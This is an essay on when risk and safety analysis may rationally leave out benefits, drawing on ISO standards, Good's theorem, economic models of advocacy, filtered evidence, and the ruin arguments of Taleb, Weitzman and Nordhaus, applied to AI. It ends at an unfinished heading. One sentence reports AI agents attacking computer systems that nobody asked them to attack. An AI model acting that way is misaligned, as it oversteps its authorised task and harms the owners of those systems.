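# When safety work may rationally ignore good outcomes

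## What it means to look only at what can go wrong

Downside-only attention means studying how something can fail or do harm while leaving out its possible benefits. Safety engineers and insurers work this way much of the time. So do red teams, the groups an organisation assigns to attack its own plans or systems to find their weaknesses. Many researchers who assess the risks of artificial intelligence have adopted the same practice.

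There are two arguments for looking only at what can go wrong. The first is division of labour, since other people already look after the benefits. This resembles some of the reasons that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given for talking mostly about risks. The second is the possibility of ruin, a loss that leaves no chance to continue and that no ordinary gain can offset. Critics reply that one-sided attention distorts the overall judgment of whether to go ahead, given all the gains and losses, and that it does most damage when it influences the people who must decide.

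Both sides speak of "ignoring the upside", where the upside is the benefits an option may bring, along with their size and probability. The phrase covers several quite different practices, some of which need much more defence than others.

### Searching, estimating, deciding

An engineer working on a footbridge may search for failure modes, the specific ways the bridge can fail, such as corrosion at a joint or a crowd walking in step. She may also estimate how likely a collapse is and how much harm it would do. Someone, more often the town council than the engineer, must decide whether to build the bridge.

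Standards bodies keep roughly these activities apart. The International Organization for Standardization's general guidelines, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), have separate clauses for risk identification, risk analysis and risk evaluation. Evaluation in this vocabulary is narrower than deciding what to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same stages for the most capable AI systems, describes it as comparing the estimated risk with criteria that the organisation set beforehand. The paper discusses the choice among courses of action (release, delay, restriction, further precautions) under a separate heading, where it states that an organisation often has to weigh potential benefits along with potential harms.

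Ignoring the upside during the search is a way of directing attention. The search produces a list of hazards, and the bridge's value to the town doesn't affect whether each entry is correct. The engineer does need to know what the bridge is for. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or "Guide 51", is a guide for people who write safety standards. Its procedure begins with the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, and only then turns to hazards. But the engineer can know that cyclists will use the bridge without knowing how much they will benefit from it.

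She has less freedom to ignore good news when she estimates risk. She can estimate how likely a collapse is and how much harm it would do without counting the town's gains from the bridge, and her estimate may still be good. But she has to include evidence that a collapse is unlikely, such as the load tests that the bridge passed. Benefits and passed tests are easy to confuse because both are good news. Even the benefits can't be separated completely from an estimate of loss. ISO/IEC count exposure to a hazard as part of the probability of harm, and a useful bridge will have more people on it if it falls.

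When someone is deciding whether to build something, ignoring the benefits amounts to estimating them at zero, rather than just directing attention elsewhere. That estimate is usually bad, and it hides the forgone benefit, which is what people lose when someone refuses, delays or restricts an option.

### Two official meanings of "risk"

These activities are harder to keep apart because standards bodies use "risk" in two senses. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", with a note that an effect is a deviation from the expected and can be positive, negative or both. By this definition, if a town hopes for visitors, the risk of building its footbridge includes the chance that it will draw twice as many as planned. A joint ISO/IEC definition instead combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health,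 or damage to property or the environment. This second definition excludes gains, however uncertain or large they are.

ISO wrote its broad definition of risk for organisations of every type, which may exceed their objectives as well as fall short of them. In the safety field, however, ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) describes risk management as focused on preventing and mitigating harm, and refers the reader to Guide 51.

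Work on AI draws on both traditions. Ziosi and colleagues borrow the sequence of stages from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for the content, because they consider it suited to settings where protecting human life is the main objective. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers advanced models whose trained parameters anyone can download, instead starts risk management with the benefits of open release. It lists outside scrutiny, easier research, wider adoption and a spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. A reader who missed this difference between the two documents could easily mistake the absence of benefits from a harm analysis for a finding that there are none.

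Neither definition is enough to decide whether to go ahead. ISO's broad definition treats risk as deviation from the expected, so on a strict reading a benefit that everyone expects, and that occurs, is not part of the risk. It has to enter the decision through the objectives. Benefits can also enter under the narrow definition, because ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and list suitability for purpose and cost effectiveness among the things that can determine the tolerable level. For example, Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Nobody could derive that limit from the harm of a crash alone, because harm alone would justify only a limit of zero, which would ground every aircraft.

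### Two designs, and the option of building neither

A small calculation shows where counting losses alone works and where it fails. It uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an accident would cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit. Design A brings a benefit of 100 and a 5% chance of the accident, so its expected loss is 50. Design B brings the same benefit with a 2% chance of the accident, so its expected loss is 20. Not building either design brings no benefit and no loss.

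| Option | Benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Design B | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Not building | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Design B, if its safeguards reduce its usefulness | 60 | 20 | 40 |

An analyst who looks only at expected losses will correctly rank B above A, because the benefits are equal and so don't affect the ranking. An engineer is in this position when the client has already decided to build and wants the safest version of a fixed product.

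The same analyst will rank not building above both designs, which means forgoing B's net value of 80. The analyst would still rank not building first if the benefit were 100,000, because every design with any chance of an accident has an expected loss above zero. Since counting only losses favours not building whatever the design, the ranking doesn't help the client judge whether this one is worth building.

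Comparing only expected losses can also rank A and B wrongly, because safeguards often reduce a design's benefit. Suppose B is safer because it runs more slowly, and this lowers its benefit to 60. Its net value then falls to 40, below A's 50, even though its expected loss is still 30 lower than A's. Comparing losses alone ranks the two designs correctly only if B gives up less than 30 in benefit.

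Real figures are rarely this clean. Expected value treats a 5% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a sure loss of 50, but people who worry about ruin reject that equivalence. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and for effects on public goods and harms that are hard to measure. These are good reasons to distrust a precise net value, but not to count the benefits as zero, since benefits that are hard to measure still exist.

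### The principle of total evidence

Suppose a decision-maker has both the loss figures and the benefit figures but reads only the loss figures. The standard objection in philosophy is that this violates the principle of total evidence, which Rudolf Carnap stated in 1950. *The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz 2025) says that the probability a person actually assigns to a hypothesis H should be P(H | E), the probability of H given E, where E is all the relevant evidence available to her. She may leave out irrelevant evidence because, by definition, it doesn't change the probability. Carnap considered the requirement part of the methodology of induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* supplement.

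In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked what could justify requiring people to use all the evidence they have. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells his example of a racehorse named Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given everything the bettor knows, including that. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, both numbers are correct relative to their own evidence. Everybody would rather bet using the second number, but it is not obvious why.

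In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who can make a free observation before she chooses never does worse in expectation by making it, and sometimes does better. Schurz illustrates the proof with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Carrying it therefore has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so she leaves it at home. If she can check a barometer first, she will take the umbrella only when the barometer has fallen. The chance of rain is then 95% and carrying the umbrella is worth 2.8. If the barometer has not fallen, the chance is 15% and carrying it is worth −0.4. For the overall chance of rain to be 20%, the barometer must fall on one day in sixteen. Looking is therefore worth 2.8 ÷ 16, or about 0.18 a day, compared with 0 for always leaving the umbrella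 at home.

The general reason is a fact about averages. Let f(j, k) be the value of act j if the observation turns out as k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

On the left, the chooser picks the best act for each result and then adds up, while on the right she must pick a single act for all results. The two sides are equal only when one act is best whatever the observation shows. The proof assumes that looking uses no resources and does not change the events on which success depends. Ayer's bettor already had his evidence, whereas Good's chooser seeks hers, but Torsell reports Good's reply that consulting a record one already holds is also an observation.

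The theorem also applies to benefits. Suppose the decision-maker thinks design A, which has an expected loss of 50, is equally likely to bring a benefit of 100 or 20. If she decides at once, she builds it, because the average benefit is 60 and her expected net gain is 10. If she first finds out the benefit, she builds only when it is 100, and her expected net gain rises to 25. Finding out is therefore worth 15 to her. If a study of the benefits costs more than that, she may reasonably skip it, but she then has to act on her best estimate of the benefit, which is 60, rather than on zero.

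If the expected loss had been 200, she would have refused whatever the study found, so the study would have been worth nothing. This is a sound reason not to examine the upside, but it requires some idea of how large the upside could be. Those who appeal to ruin also have to show that real decisions are like this.

### A one-sided search

Good's assumption that evidence takes no resources does not fit someone searching for failures. In *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, Patrick Suppes objected to Carnap that many statistical procedures in use rely on only part of the experimental data because the full data are too unwieldy. Someone searching for failures faces a similar limit, because attention is scarce and the search uses a great deal of it.

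Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, describes a person who spends an hour outside Grand Central Station in New York counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To keep count, she ignores the street and draws no inferences from the rest of what she knows. Friedman calls the norms of inquiry "zetetic", from the Greek for seeking. A central one is that if you want to answer a question, you ought to do what is necessary to answer it. The familiar norms of belief allow a person to believe, at any time, whatever her excellent evidence supports. So while she counts, she ought not to form some beliefs that those norms permit, and Friedman thinks this is a real conflict.

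Friedman makes clear that the licence to ignore evidence is limited. The window-counter succeeds by leaving evidence unused for a while, but she never believes anything her evidence doesn't support. Similarly, an engineer looking for failure modes may go a month without thinking about the benefits of the bridge, but that gives her no reason to think they are small.

Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of norm relate. Friedman argues that they form a single domain. Domínguez, in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, opposes merging them, and Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, holds that norms of inquiry are practical and not distinctively epistemic. The engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute. If Falbo is right, the norms of inquiry apply to how she spends her month but not to what she should believe at the end of it. If Friedman is right, they still excuse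 her only from what would distract her from the question she is trying to answer.

Whether an engineer may ignore a bridge's benefits depends on the question she is answering. They are a distraction from "How can this bridge fail?" but part of the answer to "Should the town build it?" The same norm that lets her ignore the benefits when answering the first question requires her, or somebody else, to examine them when answering the second. She can give the council a list of failure modes, or tell it that there is a 5% chance of losing 1,000, without considering the benefits. But if she then tells the council not to build, she is answering a question she has not yet investigated.

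## The case from division of labour

In the argument from division of labour, some people look for dangers, others look for benefits, and decision-makers use the work of both. Someone who makes this argument can think the benefits are enormous, as long as she thinks they will get enough attention without her.

### Amodei's reasons for talking about risk

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains why he and Anthropic had said little about the upside of powerful AI and would probably keep talking mostly about its risks. His first reason is leverage. He expects market forces to drive the basic development of AI and many of its benefits unless the risks derail everything, but he thinks people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are.

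This is an argument about what one more person's effort would change. Suppose a benefit worth 1,000 has a 95% chance of arriving, and a researcher could raise that to 95.1% by working on it. She could instead reduce the chance of a loss of 500 from 10% to 8%. Working on the benefit adds 1 in expected value and working on the loss adds 10, so she should work on the loss, even though less is at stake. But to work this out, she needed a rough idea of the benefit, and in particular of how little it depended on her.

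Amodei's other reasons are mostly about how the head of an AI company sounds. Describing wonderful benefits can make him seem like a propagandist, and he thinks that spending too much time "talking your book", or promoting what you have invested in, is bad for the soul. He dislikes hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes people take the upside less seriously. These may be good reasons for a chief executive to say little about benefits, but they hardly apply to a health economist with no shares in the company.

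Amodei wrote the essay to describe the benefits of AI in health, neuroscience, economic development, peace and work. He calls it critical to have an inspiring vision as well as a plan to fight fires, because fear alone does not motivate people enough. So he defends talking more about risks than about benefits, which is a weaker position than ignoring the benefits entirely.

### Amodei's position in 2026

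Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, discusses the risks at length. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, and on leverage he seems right. If anything, Amodei's essay strengthens the argument. Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian countries would keep going. If nobody can slow AI much, warnings about it can't reduce the benefit much.

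In a note to the essay, Amodei adds the condition that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to turn up evidence of a lack of danger too. A researcher who meets this condition has to count the tests that a system passed, as the engineer does when estimating the risk of a collapse.

The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His two reasons are AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He does not propose to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

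This weakens the leverage argument, which rests on the assumption that most of the benefits will arrive whatever the speaker does. Someone who campaigns for a delay is trying to change when those benefits arrive, and needs some estimate of what people would lose by waiting. Amodei seems to accept this. He opens the essay with the diseases that AI might cure, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

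### Why two advocates can find more than one neutral investigator

Amodei's argument explains why a person might choose to work on risks. Economists have asked the related question of why an employer would hire people to argue for one side instead of a neutral investigator. Courts and governments both use such advocates. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1994) discusses how a state can produce information for its decisions by giving official standing to advocates of specific interests. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole 1999) gives the standard explanation for using advocates, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank 2003) restates and extends.

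In the model, a decision-maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. For a product already on limited sale, A might be to restrict it further and B to sell it to everyone. There may be a good argument for A and, independently, a good argument for B. Searching for either argument takes effort K and succeeds with probability x, which is the chance that the argument exists multiplied by the chance that a search finds it if it does. If only one argument is found, the decision-maker follows it. If both are found, they cancel out and she keeps the status quo, as she does if neither is found.

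The employer cannot prove how hard anyone searched or what they found, so she cannot write a contract that pays for either effort or findings. She bases pay on the decision instead, because everyone can see it.

Suppose K is 1 and x is 40%, and she hires one neutral investigator to search both sides. She can't pay him for the status quo, because he could earn that by doing nothing, so she offers a bonus if the decision is A or B. If he searches one side, he has a 40% chance of the bonus. If he searches both, he gets it only when exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. The second search takes effort worth 1 and raises his chance of the bonus by only 8 percentage points, so he won't do it unless the bonus is at least 12.5. At that bonus, his expected pay is 0.48 × 12.5 = 6, for effort worth 2.

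Now suppose the decision-maker hires two advocates and pays one only if the decision is A and the other only if it is B. Each advocate wins when her own search succeeds and her opponent's fails, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. An advocate who does not search never wins, so a bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make each of them search. Each then expects to earn 1, and the decision-maker gets both searches for 2 instead of 6.

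In general, the neutral investigator needs a bonus of K / [x(1 − 2x)] and an advocate needs K / [x(1 − x)]. Once x reaches one half, no bonus will get the investigator to search twice. If x is 60%, for example, one search gives him a 60% chance of the bonus and two searches give him 48%, so the second would cost him effort and lower his expected pay. A bonus of about 4.2K would still be enough to get each advocate to search.

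The investigator in this model has no preferred answer, but he stops looking because contrary evidence would reduce his pay. Much of the result therefore depends on paying people for decisions. Kim (2014) finds that partisans still cost less than impartial agents when contracts can depend on the information supplied. Palumbo, however, finds that an unbiased investigator is sometimes better, depending on how likely a search is to find anything. Investigators can also have motives other than money. *Whose Bias?* (2021) cites a result by Che and Kartik that an adviser has more incentive to gather information when her opinion differs from the decision-maker's. A safety researcher who thinks her managers are too optimistic may search hard because she expects the evidence to change their minds.

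Beniers and colleagues add that timing matters when both advocates search over two periods. If strong evidence for selling the product appears in the first period, the advocate for restriction can achieve a draw at best. If she earns nothing for a draw, she stops searching, even though she could still find evidence that would prevent a mistake. A safety team that got credit only for blocking products would have the same reason to neglect a plainly useful one.

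The decision-maker can pay the advocates for draws, which means overpaying them, or she can make them take turns and set the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. Many European governments budget by turns, with spending ministries arguing for money first and the finance ministry then looking for cuts. Taking turns slows the decision or, if time is short, leaves less time for each search.

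### Interested parties and divided scientific labour

Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates cannot hide what they find. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had already considered parties who can conceal information but not falsify it, such as a car seller who may keep quiet about the mileage but may not lie about it. Beniers and colleagues summarise the result by distinguishing two kinds of decision-maker.

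If a seller doesn't mention a car's mileage, a sophisticated buyer infers that it probably isn't low, because he would have told her if it were. A seller whose car has middling mileage then gains by revealing it, because otherwise she will assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to each higher mileage, until only sellers of the worst cars stay silent. This buyer can learn a great deal from one self-interested seller, but only if she knows that he has the figure and could show it to her. An unsophisticated buyer learns only what people tell her. She benefits from hearing several parties with conflicting interests, because each fact is then more likely to help someone who knows it and so has a reason to tell her.

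Philosophers of science have a different argument for dividing the work. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members among rival methods. Suppose ten scientists using the more promising method would have a 60% chance of solving a problem, and eight would have a 58% chance, since the last two add little. Two scientists using the less promising method would have a 15% chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, splitting the scientists eight and two gives a 1 − 0.42 × 0.85, or about 64%, chance of solving the problem. The community does better with the split, even if all ten agree about which method is more promising.

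Kitcher also suggested that ambition can produce such a split. Each of the ten scientists on the popular method has a 6% chance of being the one who succeeds, while each of the two on the neglected method has a 7.5% chance.

A researcher may sensibly work on dangers because few others do, without believing that the dangers are more likely than the benefits. But in Kitcher's case, once one scientist solves the problem, everybody has the solution, whichever method she used. In safety research, somebody still has to weigh the findings about danger against the findings about benefit before they settle anything.

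### Whether anyone studies the upside

The case from division of labour depends on three premises: somebody else studies the good outcomes, somebody combines that work with the safety work, and the person combining them knows how each side selected its evidence.

Market forces can lead companies to build useful products without leading anyone to study how useful they are. A company wants to know what its customers will pay, which leaves out benefits to people who cannot pay and gains that spread to everyone, such as the end of an epidemic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025), a commentary from a US think tank, criticises people who warn about AI for mentioning its benefits only in phrases like "curing disease". It calls the available answers on what the benefits are and how to realise them "shockingly under-developed".

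The commentary praises *Machines of Loving Grace* as an attempt to fill this gap, which counts against the leverage argument. If others were studying the upside, the chief executive of an AI company would not have needed to do it himself. Amodei describes his essay as a starting prompt for a group of experts in biology, economics and other fields who could do it better. He also gives examples of benefits that markets did not fully deliver, writing that regulation or misplaced fears substantially reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.

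The two sides may also have very different resources. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, model two adversaries who buy public evidence to influence a decision-maker. When evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and the other collects more, which widens the imbalance. People in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicted. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials deliver a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that official investigation may still be better because private parties can investigate only as far as they can afford to.

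In AI, the imbalance could favour either side. A company that wants to release a model can usually outspend a small safety group, but a benefit that no company can sell may have no advocate.

### Who combines the two

In court a judge or jury hears both sides, and for the footbridge a council does. With an AI model it may be unclear who has this job. In the June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the most capable models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, and that the government should block the release of those that fail. He also says that regulating a product can directly reduce its benefits. Under his rule a failed test would be enough to block a release, so officials would have to consider the benefits when they set the standard, as with the US limit on aircraft failures. An independent safety authority could then apply the standard without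 considering benefits.

A decision-maker who hears from advisers on both sides may still learn little if she can't check their claims. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) examines "cheap talk", economists' term for claims that anyone can make freely and nobody can verify. In the main outcomes it considers, making the second adviser more biased never leaves the decision-maker better off.

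This matters for AI because there are very different kinds of evidence about it. A red team can often reproduce a failure in front of people who doubt it, and the economics of advocacy applies well to such evidence. It applies much less well when one person forecasts that a future model will cause a catastrophe and another that it will cure most diseases.

Even when facts can be checked, adding an opposing advocate does not guarantee that all of them will be revealed. Gentzkow and Kamenica identify a condition that determines whether additional advocates necessarily increase the information revealed. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, Emons and Fluet find that when reporting is costly, opposed parties typically do not reveal everything, and the decision-maker can sometimes do better by refusing to hear one of them.

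*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studies a procedure in which advocates with conflicting interests report publicly in turn. The first report determines how much the second advocate must prove, and in the efficient equilibrium both tell the truth. An AI company could try something similar by publishing its case for a release and then letting its safety team reply publicly.

### Correcting for selected evidence

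Someone who combines the two sides still has to work out how much a one-sided report should change her mind. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) discusses a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The right conclusion depends on why he mentioned those three. If he chose them before flipping, they favour the heads coin by 2³, or 8 to 1. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the evidence favours the tails coin by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Yudkowsky's rule is to update on both what the speaker said and how he chose what to say.

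The same rule applies to a safety report. Suppose a team reports five failures of an AI system on some task, and the reader thinks the failure rate is either 50% or 25%. If the five failures came from n trials and the team reported every failure, the odds in favour of 50% are

(0.5⁵ × 0.5ⁿ⁻⁵) ÷ (0.25⁵ × 0.75ⁿ⁻⁵) = 32 × (2/3)ⁿ⁻⁵.

| Trials | What five failures favour |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50%, by 32 to 1 |
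| 10 | 50%, by about 4 to 1 |
| 14 | 25%, by about 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 25%, by about 14 to 1 |

A reader who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely should give the 50% rate a probability of 97% after five failures in five trials, but only 7% after five failures in twenty. The difference comes entirely from the fifteen successes, which a list of failures leaves out.

Suppose the report does not give the number of trials, and the reader thinks 5 and 20 equally likely. She should then favour the 25% rate by about 4.4 to 1, because five failures in five trials would be rare at either rate, whereas five in twenty is the most likely result at 25%. If she knows that the team kept testing until it had five failures, she learns nothing from the report about which rate is right, since the team would eventually have reached five at either rate. An engineer can still use such a list to make repairs.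 To estimate a failure rate, she needs the team to publish the number of trials and how it chose them, which Amodei's condition of an honest hunt also requires.

The other remedy is to add an opponent. Yudkowsky describes the theory behind court trials, which is that either the prosecution or the defence will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer, but only on questions with two sides. Decisions about AI often have more. If one side argues for release and the other for refusal, perhaps nobody will look into a release limited to hospitals. Dewatripont and Tirole rate the two arguers more highly because they assume the lone investigator works only for pay, so an organisation that can find a curious inquirer has less need of advocates.

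Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. If a person already knows her own side's best evidence, an opponent's leaving it out gives her no reason to think there must be more. A developer who knows that its model passed fifteen tests should count them, but it can't dismiss the five failures just because the safety team was looking for failures.

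## The case from rare and ruinous losses

Even when the work is divided, somebody still has to weigh losses against gains. According to the argument from ruin, this is sometimes unnecessary: if a possible loss is bad enough, no gain could change the decision, so nobody needs to know how large the gains are. The argument has several versions with different premises. Most give good reasons to limit risk, but a limit on risk doesn't by itself justify ignoring the gains from options that stay within it.

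### Repeated exposure

A gambler who faces a 1% chance of bankruptcy in every round has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 rounds and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

Repeating a bet can have a high expected value even when it will probably end in ruin. Suppose a gambler stakes her whole fortune each round, with a 1% chance of losing it all and a 99% chance of growing it by 10%. Her expected wealth grows by a factor of 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 per round, so after 100 rounds it is about 5,000 times her starting fortune. But there is a 63% chance that she has nothing by then. The average is high because in the remaining cases she has almost 14,000 times her starting fortune.

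Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use the same arithmetic in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Someone who accepts a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin as reasonable will accept the next one too, and after enough such risks ruin is almost certain. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

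That claim is too strong. One exposure to a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin leaves a 99.99% chance of survival. Ruin becomes certain only if the exposures never end and the risk doesn't fall fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every round, the probabilities add up to only 2%, so the gambler has about a 98% chance of never going bankrupt.

Repetition does support setting a budget for risk. To have a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds, the gambler can accept about a 0.1% risk of ruin in each. She should judge each risk together with the ones she expects to take later, which people often forget to do. But she has to choose the 90% target, and what she hopes to gain by playing could reasonably affect that choice.

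### Ruin as an infinite loss

Another argument from Taleb and colleagues applies even to a single exposure. They measure harm by adding up destruction for as long as it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever is an infinite harm. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss. They write that gains are "necessarily finite", so no gain can balance the risk.

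They offer this as a version of the precautionary principle, which in its strong forms requires precautions against a serious danger before anyone has proved that the danger is real. Their version applies only when the harm could be irreversible and spread through a whole system, and when the risk has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, since a single person can own more than the poorest two billion, while human weight has a thin one, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults.

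Their rule would require anyone introducing genetically modified crops to establish with near-certainty that the crops are safe, because they can spread uncontrollably and crossbreed with wild plants. The rule doesn't apply to small amounts of nuclear power. An accident can do great damage, but the damage stays local, and people have studied it well enough for cost-benefit analysis to make sense.

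The argument depends on gains being finite, which Taleb and colleagues assert but do not defend. If a permanent loss is infinite because it lasts forever, then a permanent gain, such as the eradication of a disease, should be infinite too, and the two cannot be meaningfully weighed against each other. If the future is merely very long, both the loss and the gain are finite, and their sizes have to be compared.

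Infinite losses also make it impossible to rank dangerous options. A one-in-a-million chance of ruin has the same expected loss as a one-in-two chance, although nobody would be indifferent between them. And since almost anything people do has some remote chance of contributing to a global disaster, almost every option has the same infinite expected loss. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by assigning practically zero probability to some risks, such as those from natural variations that the Earth has survived for over 3 billion years. This is sensible, but it means somebody has to estimate a probability to know whether the rule applies.

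People who take catastrophe seriously can disagree about that estimate. The economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that genetically modified crops are much less worrying than climate change. Evolution has already tried countless mutations, so he thought a plant carrying a gene chosen for human purposes was unlikely to outcompete wild plants. Taleb and colleagues use evolution to argue the opposite. A natural mutation spreads slowly and dies out locally if it is harmful, but farmers can plant an engineered variety across much of the world before anyone discovers its faults.

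### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's argument about catastrophe doesn't assume that any loss is infinite. He started from standard economics and added the assumption that we don't know how likely extreme outcomes are.

He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one more unit in about two centuries. Let C be consumption at that time, with today's level set at 1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little, and economists often represent its value as C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much after consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much after it has fallen by 99%. Apart from a discount for time, the amount people should give up is the average of C^(−η) over all possible outcomes.

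That average is finite if the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known spread, because the tail of a bell curve thins so fast that the worst cases add almost nothing. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for the possibility that it is larger than estimated gives the distribution a heavy tail. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. With any finite number of observations, the value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite.

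Weitzman did not take this infinity literally. He put a floor under consumption to represent the end of civilisation, and tied it to λ, the rate at which a society would give up consumption to avoid a small chance of its own end. The dismal theorem is that the average grows without limit as λ does. If λ is finite, the average is too, but it depends heavily on the value of λ, about which people know very little.

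His equations make it possible to see how heavily. If η is 2 and the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is q, the largest share of its consumption that a society should give up to remove the danger is

qλ ÷ (1 + qλ).

If q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, this is about 83%, the figure Weitzman reports. It falls to 33% if λ is 100, which is roughly what studies of the value of individual lives suggest, and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000.

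These are enormous sums to pay for safety, but they come from weighing the danger against the consumption people would lose by avoiding it. Weitzman wanted economists to keep weighing policies and to include the worst cases when they do. He worried that a precautionary principle based on the theorem might "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. He also asked how the heavy tail of climate change compares with the heavy tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and admitted that he did not know.

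His fellow climate economist Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. On that assumption, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact has a million zeros after the decimal point. Societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive. Nordhaus would therefore treat near-zero consumption as extremely, but not infinitely, bad.

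He also showed that a heavy tail produces the infinity only if η is large enough. In his simplified model, the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to cᵏ, so a small k means a heavy tail. The average that Weitzman calculates is infinite only if η is at least k + 1. To estimate k, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With a k of 3, within the range of his estimates, η would have to be at least 4, whereas Weitzman used 2. Even the lowest estimate of k, about 2.3, would require an η of at least about 3.3.

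This is good evidence about national disasters but weak evidence about global ruin. Countries that collapsed in those decades could still trade with countries that had not, and no economic record can include human extinction. As Taleb and colleagues point out, evidence of ruin arrives too late to use. Nordhaus also used ice cores to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most 12°C, which limits the tail. Weitzman had already replied to such arguments that, even with a limit on the temperature, nobody knows how much damage that much warming would do, and that replacing infinity with a very large number makes the answer depend on whatever limit the analyst chose.

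Nordhaus's other point, that the theorem contains no policies, matters more for deciding what to do. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they might account for most of the expected loss and still be irrelevant to every choice people have. A decision-maker needs to know how much each option would change the chance of catastrophe, and what else it would change.

The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities deserve consideration in political decisions. That seems right, and it may be why neither could settle the dispute with data. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

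### When the gains have a heavy tail too

A technology that nobody understands well could turn out far worse than people expect, or far better. Taleb and colleagues accept that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely in both directions, but they argue that it lowers the chance of survival whatever happens at the good extreme.

Weitzman's utility function is another reason to care more about the bad tail. When η is 2, utility is a constant minus 1/C, where C is consumption relative to its present level. Halving consumption lowers utility by 1, and no increase can raise it by more than 1. Even a chance of infinite consumption would only just make up for an equal chance of losing half. A person with these preferences therefore loses little by ignoring the heavy tail of possible gains in her own consumption.

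But not every gain loses value in this way. Saving a second life is worth as much as saving the first. Suppose a medicine has a one-in-two chance of saving 2 lives, a one-in-four chance of saving 4, a one-in-eight chance of saving 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of lives saved, so the total is infinite. If a coin toss then decides whether the medicine saves those lives or takes them, the expected net number of lives saved is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

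An analyst would clearly reject the medicine if she counted only the deaths, and just as clearly favour it if she counted only the lives saved. She could instead cut off both tails of the distribution, but her answer would then depend on where she cut each one.

### Rawls's conditions for looking only at the worst case

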